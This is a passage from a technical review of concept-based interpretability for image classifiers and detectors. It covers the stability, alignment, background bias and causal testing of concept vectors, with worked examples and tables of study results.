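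The test covered ResNet50, with 1,500 attributions per layer, and YOLOv5s, with 2,136. Smoothing left the sign unchanged in at least 90% of cases in every layer. It affected size more, with changes of up to 31.3% in the first tested layer of ResNet50 and 30.6% in the fifth of YOLOv5s, both with full vectors. In that YOLOv5s layer, 183 of the 2,136 attributions changed sign, compared with 30 in the last layer tested. With channel-only vectors, the change in size was usually two or three percentage points lower.

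In the last tested layer of ResNet50, no sign changed and the deviation was below 1%. This is unsurprising because the end of the network is nearly linear, so the gradient can't vary much. Exactly 500 of the 1,500 attributions were positive, as would happen if one of the three concepts had a positive attribution for all 500 images and the other two had a negative one. The results for YOLOv5s are more informative, since its last tested layer still had a deviation of about 14%.

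Mikriukov and colleagues conclude that unstable gradients do little harm to concept analysis, and they recommend smoothing mainly for early layers because it takes more than 50 times as much computation. This seems right for the sign of an attribution, but ranking concepts by the size of their effect requires more care, because a deviation of 30% could easily change the order of two concepts with similar effects. The test also compares two gradients along the same vector, so it doesn't measure how much the vector varies between fits. That variation is probably the larger problem for full vectors in a detector, since the angles between fits are around 50 degrees.

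### When a stable vector is wrong

High stability is only weak evidence that a vector can be trusted, although low stability is a good reason to reject one. In the two-channel layer from the discussion of fitting, an SVM gives the direction $(1, -1)$ for any sample that includes all six combinations of concept and background. Its F1 score and average cosine are both 1, so its stability is 1. But if the class score depends only on the background, every run gives the same wrong attribution.

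Adding more images does not correct this kind of error. In Wenkmann and Garreau's analysis, the vector converges to a limit that depends on the chosen concept images, including anything else they have in common. *ICON decomposition* (2026) makes the related criticism that a concept's score includes the contributions of other concepts that tend to occur with it. If legs nearly always appear above pavement in the example photographs, the vectors from repeated fits may all encode pavement to the same degree.

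Schnoor and colleagues observed the effect in their bird classifier. As they increased the number of images from 40 to 400, the scores varied less from run to run, but for some of the smoothed scores the average error, measured against the species-balanced vector, rose slightly. The vectors were converging on a direction that partly reflected species.

The same caution applies to the detector results of Mikriukov and colleagues, which show that a linear model can repeatedly find nearly the same channel mixture for each of three hand-picked body parts on artificial backgrounds. A vector for the outline of a leg patch could be just as stable as one for legs. Refitting the concept on street photographs from another source would be a harder test. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work in which vectors for the same concept had low cosine similarity when they came from different image collections,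 so a high average similarity within one collection does not guarantee high similarity between collections.

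## Checking that the vector represents the intended concept

A concept model can be accurate and have a stable vector even if the vector represents the intended concept only partly or not at all. Researchers call the degree to which a vector represents the intended concept "concept alignment".

### High accuracy without the concept

In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a concept model can be if its training images never show the concept. They used a late layer of a ResNet50 and 148 kinds of object from the Broden dataset. For "horse", for example, they first trained an ordinary concept model on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. They ran it on more photographs without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly classified as showing horses. They then trained a second concept model to separate these 50 from ordinary photographs without horses.

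Both models were tested on recognising real horses in held-out photographs. Across all 148 objects, the ordinary models were right 81% of the time and the models trained on false alarms were right 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The vectors for "sink" and "toilet", two objects that often appear in the same room, had a similarity of 0.44.

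An accuracy of 74% is therefore no evidence that a vector represents the concept, and 81% is weak evidence. But the result doesn't prove that the ordinary vectors consist mostly of context, because a model for "car" may wrongly accept a bus for its wheels, which are also part of a car. The similarity of 0.62 is partly a product of the procedure. The false alarms all scored high along the first vector, so the vector of a classifier that separates them from other photographs will tend to point the same way. Repeating the procedure with a first vector fitted to random labels would show how much similarity the selection alone creates.

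More direct evidence comes from a map of which positions contribute to the concept model's score. For a layer with $HW$ positions, the contribution of position $p$ is

$$\phi_p = \frac{b}{HW} + \sum_k v_{k,p}\, a_{k,p}$$

where $v_{k,p}$ and $a_{k,p}$ are the weight and activation of channel $k$ at that position, and $b$ is the constant term. The contributions add up to the score. For "car", Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found large contributions from wheels, but also from the road underneath. For "building", the map often highlighted an upper corner of the image, possibly because sky in the corner indicates an outdoor photograph. Vectors with one weight per channel were much less prone to this.

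Full vectors have separate weights for every position, so the weights can show whether a vector depends on location. *Explaining Explainability* recommends plotting the length of the weight vector at each position as a grid. In a network that recognises melanoma, a vector for black borders around the photograph had its largest weights at the top in early layers, so it probably represented borders elsewhere less well. Adding mirrored copies of the example images raised the concept model's accuracy but changed the grid little.

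### Measures of alignment

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three measures to report alongside ordinary accuracy. Hard accuracy is the accuracy on test images whose backgrounds they replaced with random photographs that do not contain the concept. The segmentation score is the share of the positive contributions $\phi_p$ that falls inside the concept's mask. The third measure, augmentation robustness, uses changes that leave the concept in place, such as mirroring the image or removing its colours. If such a change alters the activations by $\Delta a$ and $v$ has length 1, the robustness is

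$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v \cdot \Delta a_i|}{\lVert \Delta a_i \rVert}$$

The table compares three ways of fitting a vector on 50 images with the concept and 50 without, averaged over five repetitions.

| Fitting method | Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | full | 82.9% | 55.1% | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | full | 80.4% | 53.5% | 0.143 |
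| Fitted to masks | full | 63.3% | 59.0% | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression | channel-only | 84.8% | 57.1% | 0.186 |
| Difference of means | channel-only | 82.3% | 53.9% | 0.155 |
| Fitted to masks | channel-only | 72.8% | 60.7% | 0.225 |

The accuracy of the best models fell almost to chance on new backgrounds. Lost context may not be the only cause. Pasting leaves unnatural edges and may shift the scores of all images in the same direction. The old threshold would then no longer fit, even if the vector still ranked images with the concept above the others. A measure of ranking would distinguish this shift from a real loss of information.

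The difference of means had the lowest hard accuracy in both shapes, and more images hardly improved it. If a feature such as grass appears in 99 of 100 horse photographs, the average still contains it, while a classifier can learn from the one exception. Vectors fitted to masks performed best, but they require masks and tended to represent surfaces, such as the shiny metal of cars, more than distinctive parts.

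The other two measures, segmentation and robustness, need baselines. A map that spreads its contributions evenly has a segmentation score equal to the share of the image that the object covers, so a score of 0.16 is hard to interpret without knowing that share. High robustness is easy to achieve in a large layer because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. With 100,000 activations, roughly the size of the layer in this study, a random vector would have a robustness of about 0.997, which is higher than that of most of the fitted vectors. Robustness is therefore informative only for a vector that also recognises the concept.

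### Entangled concepts

A vector for one concept is entangled with a second concept if images with the second concept score higher along the vector than images without it. *Explaining Explainability* studies this under controlled conditions, using networks trained on three versions of a generated dataset of coloured, textured shapes. In the first, all combinations of colour, shape and texture were equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, "red" and "triangle" always occurred together.

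The similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" was not positive in the first network, slightly positive in the second, and almost as high in the third as between two fits of the same concept. The vectors for different colours often had negative similarity because a shape could have only one colour, so a vector labelled "red" also represented "not blue" and "not green".

Even mild entanglement can change a TCAV score. The second network had a class for striped triangles, for which colour was irrelevant, yet "red" received a high TCAV score, as did "stripes" and "triangle". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with a striped triangle, so according to the study, it is unlikely that the network relied on red. That seems right for the decision itself, but red was evidence for a triangle in this collection, so it could still have raised the class score slightly without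 being needed for the correct classification.

An analyst can look for entanglement by fitting vectors for several related concepts and comparing them in pairs. Some similarity is expected, as between "sky" and "blue", but a high similarity between "leg" and "pavement" would be a reason to collect examples of each without the other.

### What the negatives contribute

The difference of means depends equally on the positive and negative examples, although the analyst usually chooses the positives with care and takes the negatives from whatever is available. *Concept Activation Vectors* (Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues, 2025) shows that ridge regression with a strong penalty on the weights gives almost the same direction as the difference of means, so its result depends on the negatives just as much.

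Suppose one channel responds to tall, narrow shapes and another to clothing, and photographs of legs have average activations of $(2, 2)$. The same leg photographs then produce three different vectors:

| Negatives | Their average activations | Vector for "leg" |
|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | (0, 0) | (2, 2) |
| Lamp posts | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Torsos | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |

The second vector represents clothing, and the third, which is perpendicular to it, represents tall shapes. If the person score depends only on the clothing channel, "leg" has a positive attribution with the first two vectors and zero attribution with the third. Each of the three concept models can separate its own positives from its negatives.

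Schnoor and colleagues also tested a worst case in one layer of a classifier for small images. They manipulated the concept vector to push the attributions of three classes towards signs they had chosen in advance, which changed the TCAV scores accordingly. Because this was a deliberate attack, it does not measure how much an ordinary change of negative examples would affect a score.

In a realistic example, *Explaining Explainability* fits vectors in a melanoma network for medical features of skin lesions, such as regular and irregular blood vessels. With random skin photographs as negatives, the concept models were only 50% to 65% accurate. With photographs that doctors had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%, which looks like an improvement.

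But the vectors for opposite features became suspiciously similar. "Regular vessels" had zero or negative similarity to every other concept except "irregular vessels", with which it had a similarity of 0.11. This is probably because both vectors were computed with the same negatives, photographs without visible vessels. Subtracting the same negative average from two different positive averages makes the resulting vectors more similar. If the three averages were equally far apart, the cosine similarity would be 0.5 even if nothing else connected the two features.

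The researchers concluded that neither set of medical vectors could support an interpretation. Yet the TCAV scores were high for irregular features in malignant lesions, as a doctor would expect, and many were consistent across layers. The vectors therefore need checking even when the scores match expectations.

For a pedestrian detector, the negatives for "leg" should therefore include all three groups from the example. Refitting the vector without one group shows how much its direction depends on that group.

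### Pasting objects onto new backgrounds

Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, tested whether concept vectors depend on image backgrounds for more than 50 concepts. The concepts were 20 kinds of object from Pascal VOC and 50 from a part of ImageNet, with some overlap. They tested five classifiers (VGG16, MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and the transformers ViT and SWIN) and two detectors (YOLOv5 and DETR, which combines a convolutional backbone with a transformer).

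The researchers fitted Net2Vec vectors on unaltered photographs, using ordinary cross-entropy instead of the original loss. To make test images, they cut each object out along its mask and pasted it onto photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as fields, forests, interiors and roads. They excluded any background photograph if the object's class was among a separate classifier's top five predictions for it. For each concept, they compared the IoU on one kind of scene with the IoU on arbitrary scenes, averaged over the late layers of all seven networks.

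For bicycles, the IoU was 35.0% lower in relative terms on machinery backgrounds (an IoU of 0.40 would fall to 0.26) and 18.2% higher on open, barren land. Machinery also reduced the IoU by 37.9% for boats and 32.5% for trains, and was difficult for nearly every concept. All the machinery photographs showed engine rooms, whose pipes and metal frames a concept model could easily mistake for part of a bicycle. Such a mistake is a weakness of the vector, but it does not mean that the vector relies on the places where bicycles usually appear.

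A lower IoU is also ambiguous because the background photographs may contain unlabelled examples of the concept. The IoU for "street sign" fell by 9.7% on road scenes. The vector may partly represent roads, which would make the concept model mark some of the road as a sign, but unlabelled street signs in the photographs would also lower the IoU. The IoU for potted plants fell by 16.5% in botanical scenes, most likely because those scenes contain other plants. Schwalbe and colleagues note that their background photographs have no masks and that their filter makes mistakes.

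The study's most worrying claim is that concept models recognise wild animals less well on roads, which could conceal a danger for automated driving. Its tables, which list the change in IoU for Net2Vec vectors and for averages of vectors fitted to single images, give this claim little support.

| Animal | Road, Net2Vec | Road, averaged single-image vectors | Field, Net2Vec |
|---|---|---|---|
| African elephant | −2.2% | −2.8% | +5.5% |
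| American black bear | −1.5% | −2.0% | +2.2% |
| Red fox | −0.9% | −2.4% | +3.5% |
| Wild boar | +0.7% | +0.1% | +6.1% |
| Wood rabbit | −2.7% | −1.8% | +6.2% |

Each of these animals had only ten original test photographs, and the tables give no margins of error, so changes of 1% or 2% could be due to chance. The difference between fields and roads is larger, about 4% for foxes. Schwalbe and colleagues interpret the gains on fields as a sign that the vectors use the background as evidence. But fields also raised the IoU for trains by 14.8% and for boats by 18.0%, so it is probably just easier to segment objects against plain backgrounds.

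The original photographs provide stronger evidence that the vectors depend on an object's surroundings. The Net2Vec IoU was 21.2% higher for birds, 17.5% higher for sheep and 10.9% higher for wild boar in these photographs than on arbitrary new backgrounds. Pasting artefacts may explain some of this difference. For chairs, however, the IoU was 17.0% lower in their original surroundings, which were often cluttered.

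These numbers measure how well a concept model outlines the animal from the activations, not whether a detector finds the animal. Schwalbe and colleagues leave open whether the biases correspond to failures of the networks.

### Separating the examples from the network

A concept model may do worse on roads because of its training examples. If every fox in them stands in grass, Net2Vec finds weights that separate fox from grass, but those weights could also respond to asphalt.

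The network itself can also mix a concept with its background. In deep layers, an activation pixel on a fox also depends on the fox's surroundings, so the layer may represent a fox on grass differently from a fox on asphalt. Choosing better examples cannot fully remove that difference.

To separate the two causes, Schwalbe and colleagues fitted new vectors on images with random backgrounds and tested them in the same way. Suppose the original vector for "fox" has an IoU of 0.50 on fields and 0.40 on roads. If the new vector reaches 0.49 on roads, the bias came from the examples. If it reaches only 0.41, the network's activations are the more likely cause.

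The new backgrounds were of three kinds: ordinary photographs, mosaics of patches from such photographs, and pictures from an image generator. The resulting vectors differed clearly from the original ones and from each other. On test images with random backgrounds, the new vectors had a higher IoU than the original ones, and on unaltered photographs their IoU fell little or not at all. The improvement was especially large for some concepts, including cows, dogs, dining tables, motorbikes and people, which suggests that the original examples for these concepts were flawed. Using up to 32 new backgrounds per training image worked no better than using one.

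If the IoU on some background stays low after refitting, the background itself may be difficult. Bicycles would probably remain hard to locate in engine rooms even if the network represented them the same way everywhere. The analyst should therefore compare the remaining drop in IoU with the drops for other concepts on the same background, and suspect that the network represents a concept differently there mainly when that concept's IoU drops much further than the rest.

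### One vector per image

Even with ideal examples, a single vector may be too simple to represent a concept. If a layer represents nearby and distant cars differently, a vector fitted to all of them averages out that difference. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) instead fits a separate vector, called a local concept vector, to each image. It has one weight per channel, as in Net2Vec, and separates the object's activation pixels from the others in that image.

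The main experiments used 3,212 masks of people, vehicles and animals from COCO and six networks, including YOLOv5 and DETR. After fitting the vectors, the researchers repeatedly merged the most similar ones into larger groups. The average of a group is also a concept vector and can be used to outline the concept in new images.

In both detectors, the vectors for "car" formed groups for nearby, middle-distance and distant cars. In the four classifiers, only the nearby and middle-distance groups appeared, perhaps because those networks had been trained on photographs dominated by one large object. Vectors can differ systematically with distance and still share a direction that works for all of them, so these groups need not contradict the finding that one vector detects body parts about equally well at different sizes. The number of groups also depends partly on the researchers, who manually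 set the level at which merging stopped.

When the researchers grouped vectors for several concepts, some groups contained a mixture. The purity of a group is the share of its most common concept, so a group with six cars, three trucks and a bus has a purity of 0.6. In DETR, the average purity was 0.48 in the transformer's second encoder block but 0.22 in the last. Cars, buses and trucks overlapped in particular. Some of the confusion arose because annotators had labeled the same vehicle as both a car and a truck. "Truck" also covered vans, pickups and semi-trailers, so splitting it into narrower concepts might help.

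Local vectors can also identify unusual examples. For each vector, Mikriukov and colleagues summed the distances to all others of the same concept, then inspected the images with the largest totals. They found a capybara whose mask covered only its outline, a "person" with only a hand visible, and blurred or distorted pictures of cats. An outlier can therefore indicate a bad label as easily as a weakness in the network, and the mask is the first thing to check.

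On COCO, the group averages outlined concepts as well as Net2Vec or slightly better, while a single average over all local vectors did worse than Net2Vec. The comparison used the best-matching group average for each image, which gives that method a choice of several vectors where Net2Vec has only one. In the later background study, by contrast, the single average was slightly ahead of Net2Vec:

| Layer | Single average of local vectors, IoU | Net2Vec, IoU |
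|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Middle | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Late | 0.48 | 0.45 |

The two studies used different losses and training sets, and the IoU varied widely between concepts and networks, with standard deviations of about 0.25, so neither method is clearly more accurate. Seeing how much a concept varies is a better reason to fit local vectors than accuracy.

The main objection is that a local vector also encodes the background of its image, because that background supplies all the negatives. In the example with legs, the same pedestrian's legs would produce the vector $(0, 2)$ among lamp posts and $(2, 2)$ on an empty street. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this and treat it as useful for finding similar scenes. When they searched for the vectors closest to that of a cat beside a monitor, they found other cats beside monitors.

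The influence of the background is a serious problem for sub-concepts. Distant cars usually have more road and sky around them than nearby ones, so separate groups for distant and nearby cars could partly reflect the surroundings. When Schwalbe and colleagues changed the backgrounds, the local vectors changed much more than the Net2Vec vectors, although averaging removed most of the difference. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest pasting the same object onto several backgrounds and fitting one vector to all of them. If nearby and distant cars still form separate groups, the surroundings are a less likely explanation.

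### Checks and warning signs

Fitting the concept at several layers is also worthwhile. In one network from *Explaining Explainability*, the concept model for "cross" was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but the TCAV scores indicated a positive influence on a class at one layer and a negative influence at the next.

| Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Paste the concept onto new backgrounds | Accuracy or IoU falls much further than for other concepts on the same backgrounds |
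| Map the positions that contribute to the concept model's score | Large contributions from roads, sky or image corners |
| Fit a second vector to the false alarms of the first | The second model recognises the concept almost as well |
| Compare vectors for related concepts | Opposites are similar, or "leg" resembles "pavement" |
| Change the negatives | The vector turns sharply or an attribution changes sign |
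| Fit the concept at several layers | Accuracy is high throughout, but the attributions disagree in sign |
| Group local vectors, preferably with varied backgrounds | One concept splits into distant groups, or a group mixes several concepts |

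## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A vector for "leg" can be accurate, stable and well aligned with the concept even if the detector would draw the same boxes without it. The question of whether the network uses the concept involves three claims, each needing its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| Decodability: a concept model can predict the concept from a layer's activations | Accuracy on held-out images, compared with controls |
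| Sensitivity: the output changes when the activations move along the concept vector | The attribution, or the result of adding or removing the direction |
| Causal effect: the output changes when the concept appears in the image or disappears from it | Pairs of images that differ only in the concept |

A concept can be decodable from a network's activations without affecting its output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, a linear model could decode the count from the activations at the objects' positions, but changing those activations did not affect the answer. Apparently, no later step passed the information to the position used to compute the answer. In the middle layers, changing the activations did affect the answer even though a linear model could barely decode the count, so low decodability doesn't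 rule out use.

The output can also be sensitive to a concept vector when the concept itself has no effect. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, trained networks to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. In one dataset, 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red, and the rest were green. Changing a bar's colour had an average effect of 0.00 on the output, yet the TCAV score for colour was 0.76. A vector fitted to such images can partly represent orientation as well as colour, like the vectors in the two-channel example. The TCAV score also depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so an effect too small to show up in the average can still produce a high score.

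Finally, a concept's causal effect on the output does not show that the network relies on the particular vector or channels under study. When Dreyer and colleagues painted a dog out of an image, YOLOv6 no longer detected the frisbee, but switching off three dog channels lowered the frisbee's logit by only about 6%.

### Controls for decodability

Good held-out accuracy shows that a layer contains information about the concept, but not that the network learned it during training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, fitted linear models to AlexNet and ResNet50 networks with random, untrained weights. The images showed shapes in various colours and textures, or large letters made up of small copies of another letter. At the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet, a linear model recognised colour perfectly. It identified both the large and the small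 letters with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. In the untrained ResNet50, accuracy for the letters was about 25%.

Random filters preserve much of the information in an image, and setting negative results to zero makes some of it readable by a linear model. Suppose a concept model for "leg" scored 0.90 on a trained detector and 0.88 on an untrained copy. The 0.90 would mostly reflect the photographs and the architecture, so it would be poor evidence that the detector had learned about legs. It also would not show that the detector ignores legs, because training can make the later layers use information that was available from the start.

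The difference between the trained and untrained networks' scores is more informative than either score alone. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, training made a property easier to decode if the network had to classify it, unless accuracy was already perfect. Irrelevant properties became harder to decode but stayed above chance, so above-chance accuracy is normal even for properties the task doesn't need. When two properties predicted the label equally well, the network favoured one of them, and the other sometimes became less decodable than before training. In Inception-v3, a linear model could predict object size only in the trained network, so object size clearly passes this control.

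The same check works for mined concepts. When *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) applied CRAFT to a ResNet50 with random weights, the main concepts for "chain saw" mostly reflected colour and differed drastically from those found in trained networks.

Another control keeps the trained network and shuffles the concept labels. Accuracy on the fitting images is uninformative, because a concept model can nearly always fit those images perfectly, as Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found for all 148 of their concepts. On held-out images, shuffled labels normally give chance accuracy. The control is useful when the same items appear in both the fitting and held-out sets, as words do in texts. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a version for language models in which each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a concept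 model can succeed only by memorising the words.

Mikriukov and colleagues' collages of body parts would need a similar control, since many patches probably appear in both the fitting and the held-out images. An analyst could randomly assign each patch to group A or B and fit a model to distinguish collages of A patches from collages of B patches. If the model did well on held-out collages, memorised patches would explain part of the accuracy for "leg". A concept model with fewer weights can also memorise less. *What are They Thinking?* (2026) compresses the activations of language models to fewer and fewer dimensions and checks whether accuracy stays high.

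A raw-pixel baseline doesn't use the network. The analyst shrinks each image to the size of the layer's grid and fits a linear model to the colours, which are 4,800 numbers for a 40 by 40 grid. If this model separates legs from heads almost as well as the concept model does, an outline or an average colour may be enough for the task. A low baseline score is less informative, because an untrained layer might still make the concept easy to decode.

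### Removing a direction from the activations

To test sensitivity beyond a very small step, an analyst can remove the concept direction and run the rest of the network. For a vector $v$ of length 1 and activations $a$, the new activations are

$$a' = a - v\,(v \cdot a)$$

The dot product measures how much of the direction is present, and the formula subtracts that amount. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) proves that this is the smallest change that brings $v \cdot a$ to zero.

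Take $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $a = (3, 1)$. Then $v \cdot a = 2.6$, and

$$a' = (3, 1) - 2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.44, -1.08)$$

If the class score is $2a_1 + a_2$, it falls from 7 to 1.8. But a layer that sets negative results to zero cannot output −1.08, so the later layers receive a value that never occurred in training.

Zero may also be the wrong target. Suppose images without the concept have an average of 1.5 along $v$. To imitate such an image, the analyst should reduce 2.6 to 1.5, not to 0:

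$$a'' = (3, 1) - 1.1 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (2.34, 0.12)$$

Neither value is now negative, and the class score falls to 4.8. This is a drop of 2.2 instead of 5.2, so more than half of the first drop came from pushing the activations past the point where the concept is absent. Similarly, to add the concept to an image without it, the analyst raises the image's activations to the level typical of images that have it.

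Switching off a channel, which means setting its values to zero, is the simplest removal of this kind. Channels often have the value zero, so each value stays realistic, but the combination of values across channels may not.

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) rejects deletion tests as a measure of faithfulness because deleting a concept can produce unnatural activations. A nonlinear network can behave unpredictably on activations unlike those it normally produces, so a lower score may reflect a general disruption of the network rather than the loss of the concept. This is a good reason to distrust large removals, but a weaker objection to small changes that stay within the range of real activations.

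A comparison with random directions can help separate the effect of the concept from general damage, but the usual version is too easy to pass. In a layer with 512 channels, a random direction contains on average 1/512 of the squared length of the activations, so removing it changes them by only about 4% of their length. Removing a concept vector often changes them much more. Vectors for other concepts, or random changes of the same size, give a fairer comparison.

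Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, made such a comparison on a ResNet50. They mined ten concepts per class and ranked them by how much they favoured that class over a similar one, such as "beagle" over "English foxhound". Across 202 pairs of classes, removing the two highest-ranked concepts changed the difference between the class scores more, in the predicted direction, than removing two random concepts from the same set. However, they worked at the last layer before the class scores. When everything after a layer is linear, the effect of removing a direction is its attribution times the amount present, which is $2.0 \times 2.6 = 5.2$ in the example above. The ranking and the test therefore use nearly the same calculation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be in an earlier layer.

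### Vectors that read the concept but do not control it

A removal can fail because the vector contains directions that help the concept model but that the network does not use. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) tests linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, which minimises squared errors without a penalty on large weights. The fitted vectors predicted the target, but using them to change the activations did not have the expected effect. In a small transformer, this happened even when the fitting data included every possible input.

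With limited data, chance correlations make this worse. If the channels are uncorrelated, the least-squares weight of each channel is its covariance with the label divided by its variance. A channel that the network uses might have a covariance of 0.5 and a variance of 1, giving a weight of 0.5. An unused channel that hardly varies might have a covariance of 0.001 by chance and a variance of 0.0001, giving a weight of 10. The vector then points almost entirely along the unused channel. A penalty that adds 0.1 to each variance changes the weights to about 0.45 and 0.01.

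*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) finds a similar gap in a language model. The study used a sparse autoencoder to break the activations into features, then compared the features that a concept model gave weight to with those that most affected the language model's answer. Switching off features that were in both groups reversed the language model's true-or-false answers substantially more often than switching off the same number of features that were only in the first group.

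Removing information can also have no effect because the network holds a second copy of it. Suppose two channels both have the value 4 when a leg is present, and the class score is the larger of the two. Switching off either channel alone leaves the score at 4, but switching off both reduces it to 0. Someone who tested only one channel at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

One remedy is to remove a direction, fit the concept model again and repeat until no linear model can find the concept. *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) uses this procedure on image networks. Each round also removes some unrelated information, so the analyst should check that other concepts remain.

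*TraCE* (2026) tests the removal of a whole group of related concepts, in this case concepts for directions of motion in a video model. On 28 test clips, removing a limited number of concepts for the correct direction lowered accuracy by 22.5 percentage points, and removing all of them lowered it by 21.4. This gives no sign that the remaining concepts for that direction held copies of the same information, but each clip accounts for 3.6 points, so the test could easily miss a modest difference.

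*Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that even a clean removal tests only whether a network uses a concept, not how. If removing "leg" lowers the person score, the detector might count legs, use them to place the lower edge of the body, or merely treat them as a familiar texture.

### Editing the image

Goyal and colleagues define the causal concept effect as the average change in the output when someone changes the concept in the image and leaves everything else as it was:

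$$\mathrm{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\,[f(I) \mid do(C = 1)] - \mathbb{E}\,[f(I) \mid do(C = 0)]$$

Here $f(I)$ is the output for image $I$, and $do(C = 1)$ means setting the concept to "present", which differs from selecting images that already contain the concept. If photographs with bicycles usually show cars too, the average bicycle score will be higher in photographs with cars, even if erasing the cars would not change any score.

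Besides using the bars, Goyal and colleagues pasted an object onto photographs of bathrooms and showers and trained a ResNet50 to tell the two kinds of room apart. They controlled the image-making process, so they could produce each image with and without the concept and measure the concept's true effect. The plain comparison in the table is the average output for images with the concept minus the average for images without it.

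| Concept | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Plain comparison | Estimate from generated images | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a bar | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| Colour of a bar | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Object in a room | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| Object in a room | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

A TCAV score of 1.00 and an effect of 0.58 can both be correct, because they measure different things. The first row is misleading, because a reader who saw only the 0.76 would conclude that colour mattered.

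For ordinary photographs, the true effect is unknown because nobody can make a copy that differs only in one concept. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained an image generator and used it to produce pairs of images, one with the concept and one without, from the same random code. These pairs gave the estimates in the table, which are close to the true effects. Editing existing images with the same generator worked less well, giving 0.35 instead of 0.69 in the last row.

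A generator can also learn the correlations that the test is meant to remove. If most bicycles in its training images are beside cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest checking that a meaningless dummy concept has almost no effect and that the class has a large one. In a test with coloured digits, the dummy concept's effect was 0.003 and the class's was 0.152, out of a maximum of about 0.2. A generator that fails these checks is probably unreliable, but passing them doesn't prove that its edits change only the intended concept.

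Some edits unavoidably change more than the concept being tested. Painting out a pedestrian's legs also changes the person's height and outline, and may leave a torso floating above the road. The analyst can estimate part of this side effect with a control edit that repaints the same amount of background beside the person. Suppose the detector's average score for the person class falls from 0.85 to 0.55 without the legs, but only to 0.80 after the control edit. If both edits have similar side effects, the missing legs account for about 0.25 of the 0.30 drop. That assumption is doubtful if only one of the edits changes the person's outline.

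Opposite effects can also cancel out in an average. If legs raise the score by 0.2 for half of the pedestrians and lower it by 0.2 for the other half, the causal concept effect of legs is zero, so the analyst should look at the individual changes too.

Networks can also use the absence of a concept as evidence. In one experiment in *What is Missing?* (2026), a colourful patch counted against the class "malignant", so its absence helped the network label a malignant image correctly. A heatmap of that image showed no strong negative signal, because there was no patch to highlight. The signal appeared when the researchers inserted one. To find such effects, an analyst has to add concepts to images as well as remove them.

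### Can the concepts alone reproduce the output?

Interventions test one concept or a small group at a time. Completeness measures how well the network's output can be recovered from the scores of the whole set of concepts alone. One common measure takes the accuracy of predictions made from the concept scores and divides it by the network's own accuracy, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both. If the network is 81% accurate, predictions from the concept scores are 61% accurate, and guessing is 1% accurate, completeness is $(61-1)/(81-1) = 0.75$.

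*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* relates completeness to how well the concepts can rebuild the activations:

$$\text{completeness error} \;\le\; \text{fidelity error} \;\le\; L \times \text{reconstruction error}$$

The reconstruction error is the typical distance between the real activations and those rebuilt from the concepts. The fidelity error is the change in the output when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones in the rest of the network. The later layers can amplify a difference by at most a factor of $L$, so if the reconstruction error is 2 and $L$ is 3, the fidelity error is at most 6. The completeness error is the smallest output error that any function of the concept scores could achieve. It cannot exceed the fidelity error, which comes from one such function.

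The study tested these limits on a ResNet50 with 25,000 ImageNet photographs, using half to fit the concepts and half to measure the errors. It compared five mining methods, including NMF, PCA and a sparse autoencoder, with 5, 25 and 50 concepts. The fidelity error was about a quarter of its upper limit at the last layer before the class scores, and about a tenth after the last convolutional stage. Most of the reconstruction errors lay in directions that hardly affect the class scores. The limit is therefore valid but conservative, and a large reconstruction error doesn't necessarily mean that the explanation misses much of the output.

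The guarantee does not apply directly to fitted vectors such as TCAV's, which come without a way to rebuild the activations. Nor does it show that the concepts have the right names. Suppose a layer has two channels, and someone arbitrarily labels $a_1 + a_2$ "leg" and $a_1 - a_2$ "head". Half the sum of the two scores is $a_1$ and half their difference is $a_2$, so these concepts are perfectly complete despite their arbitrary labels.

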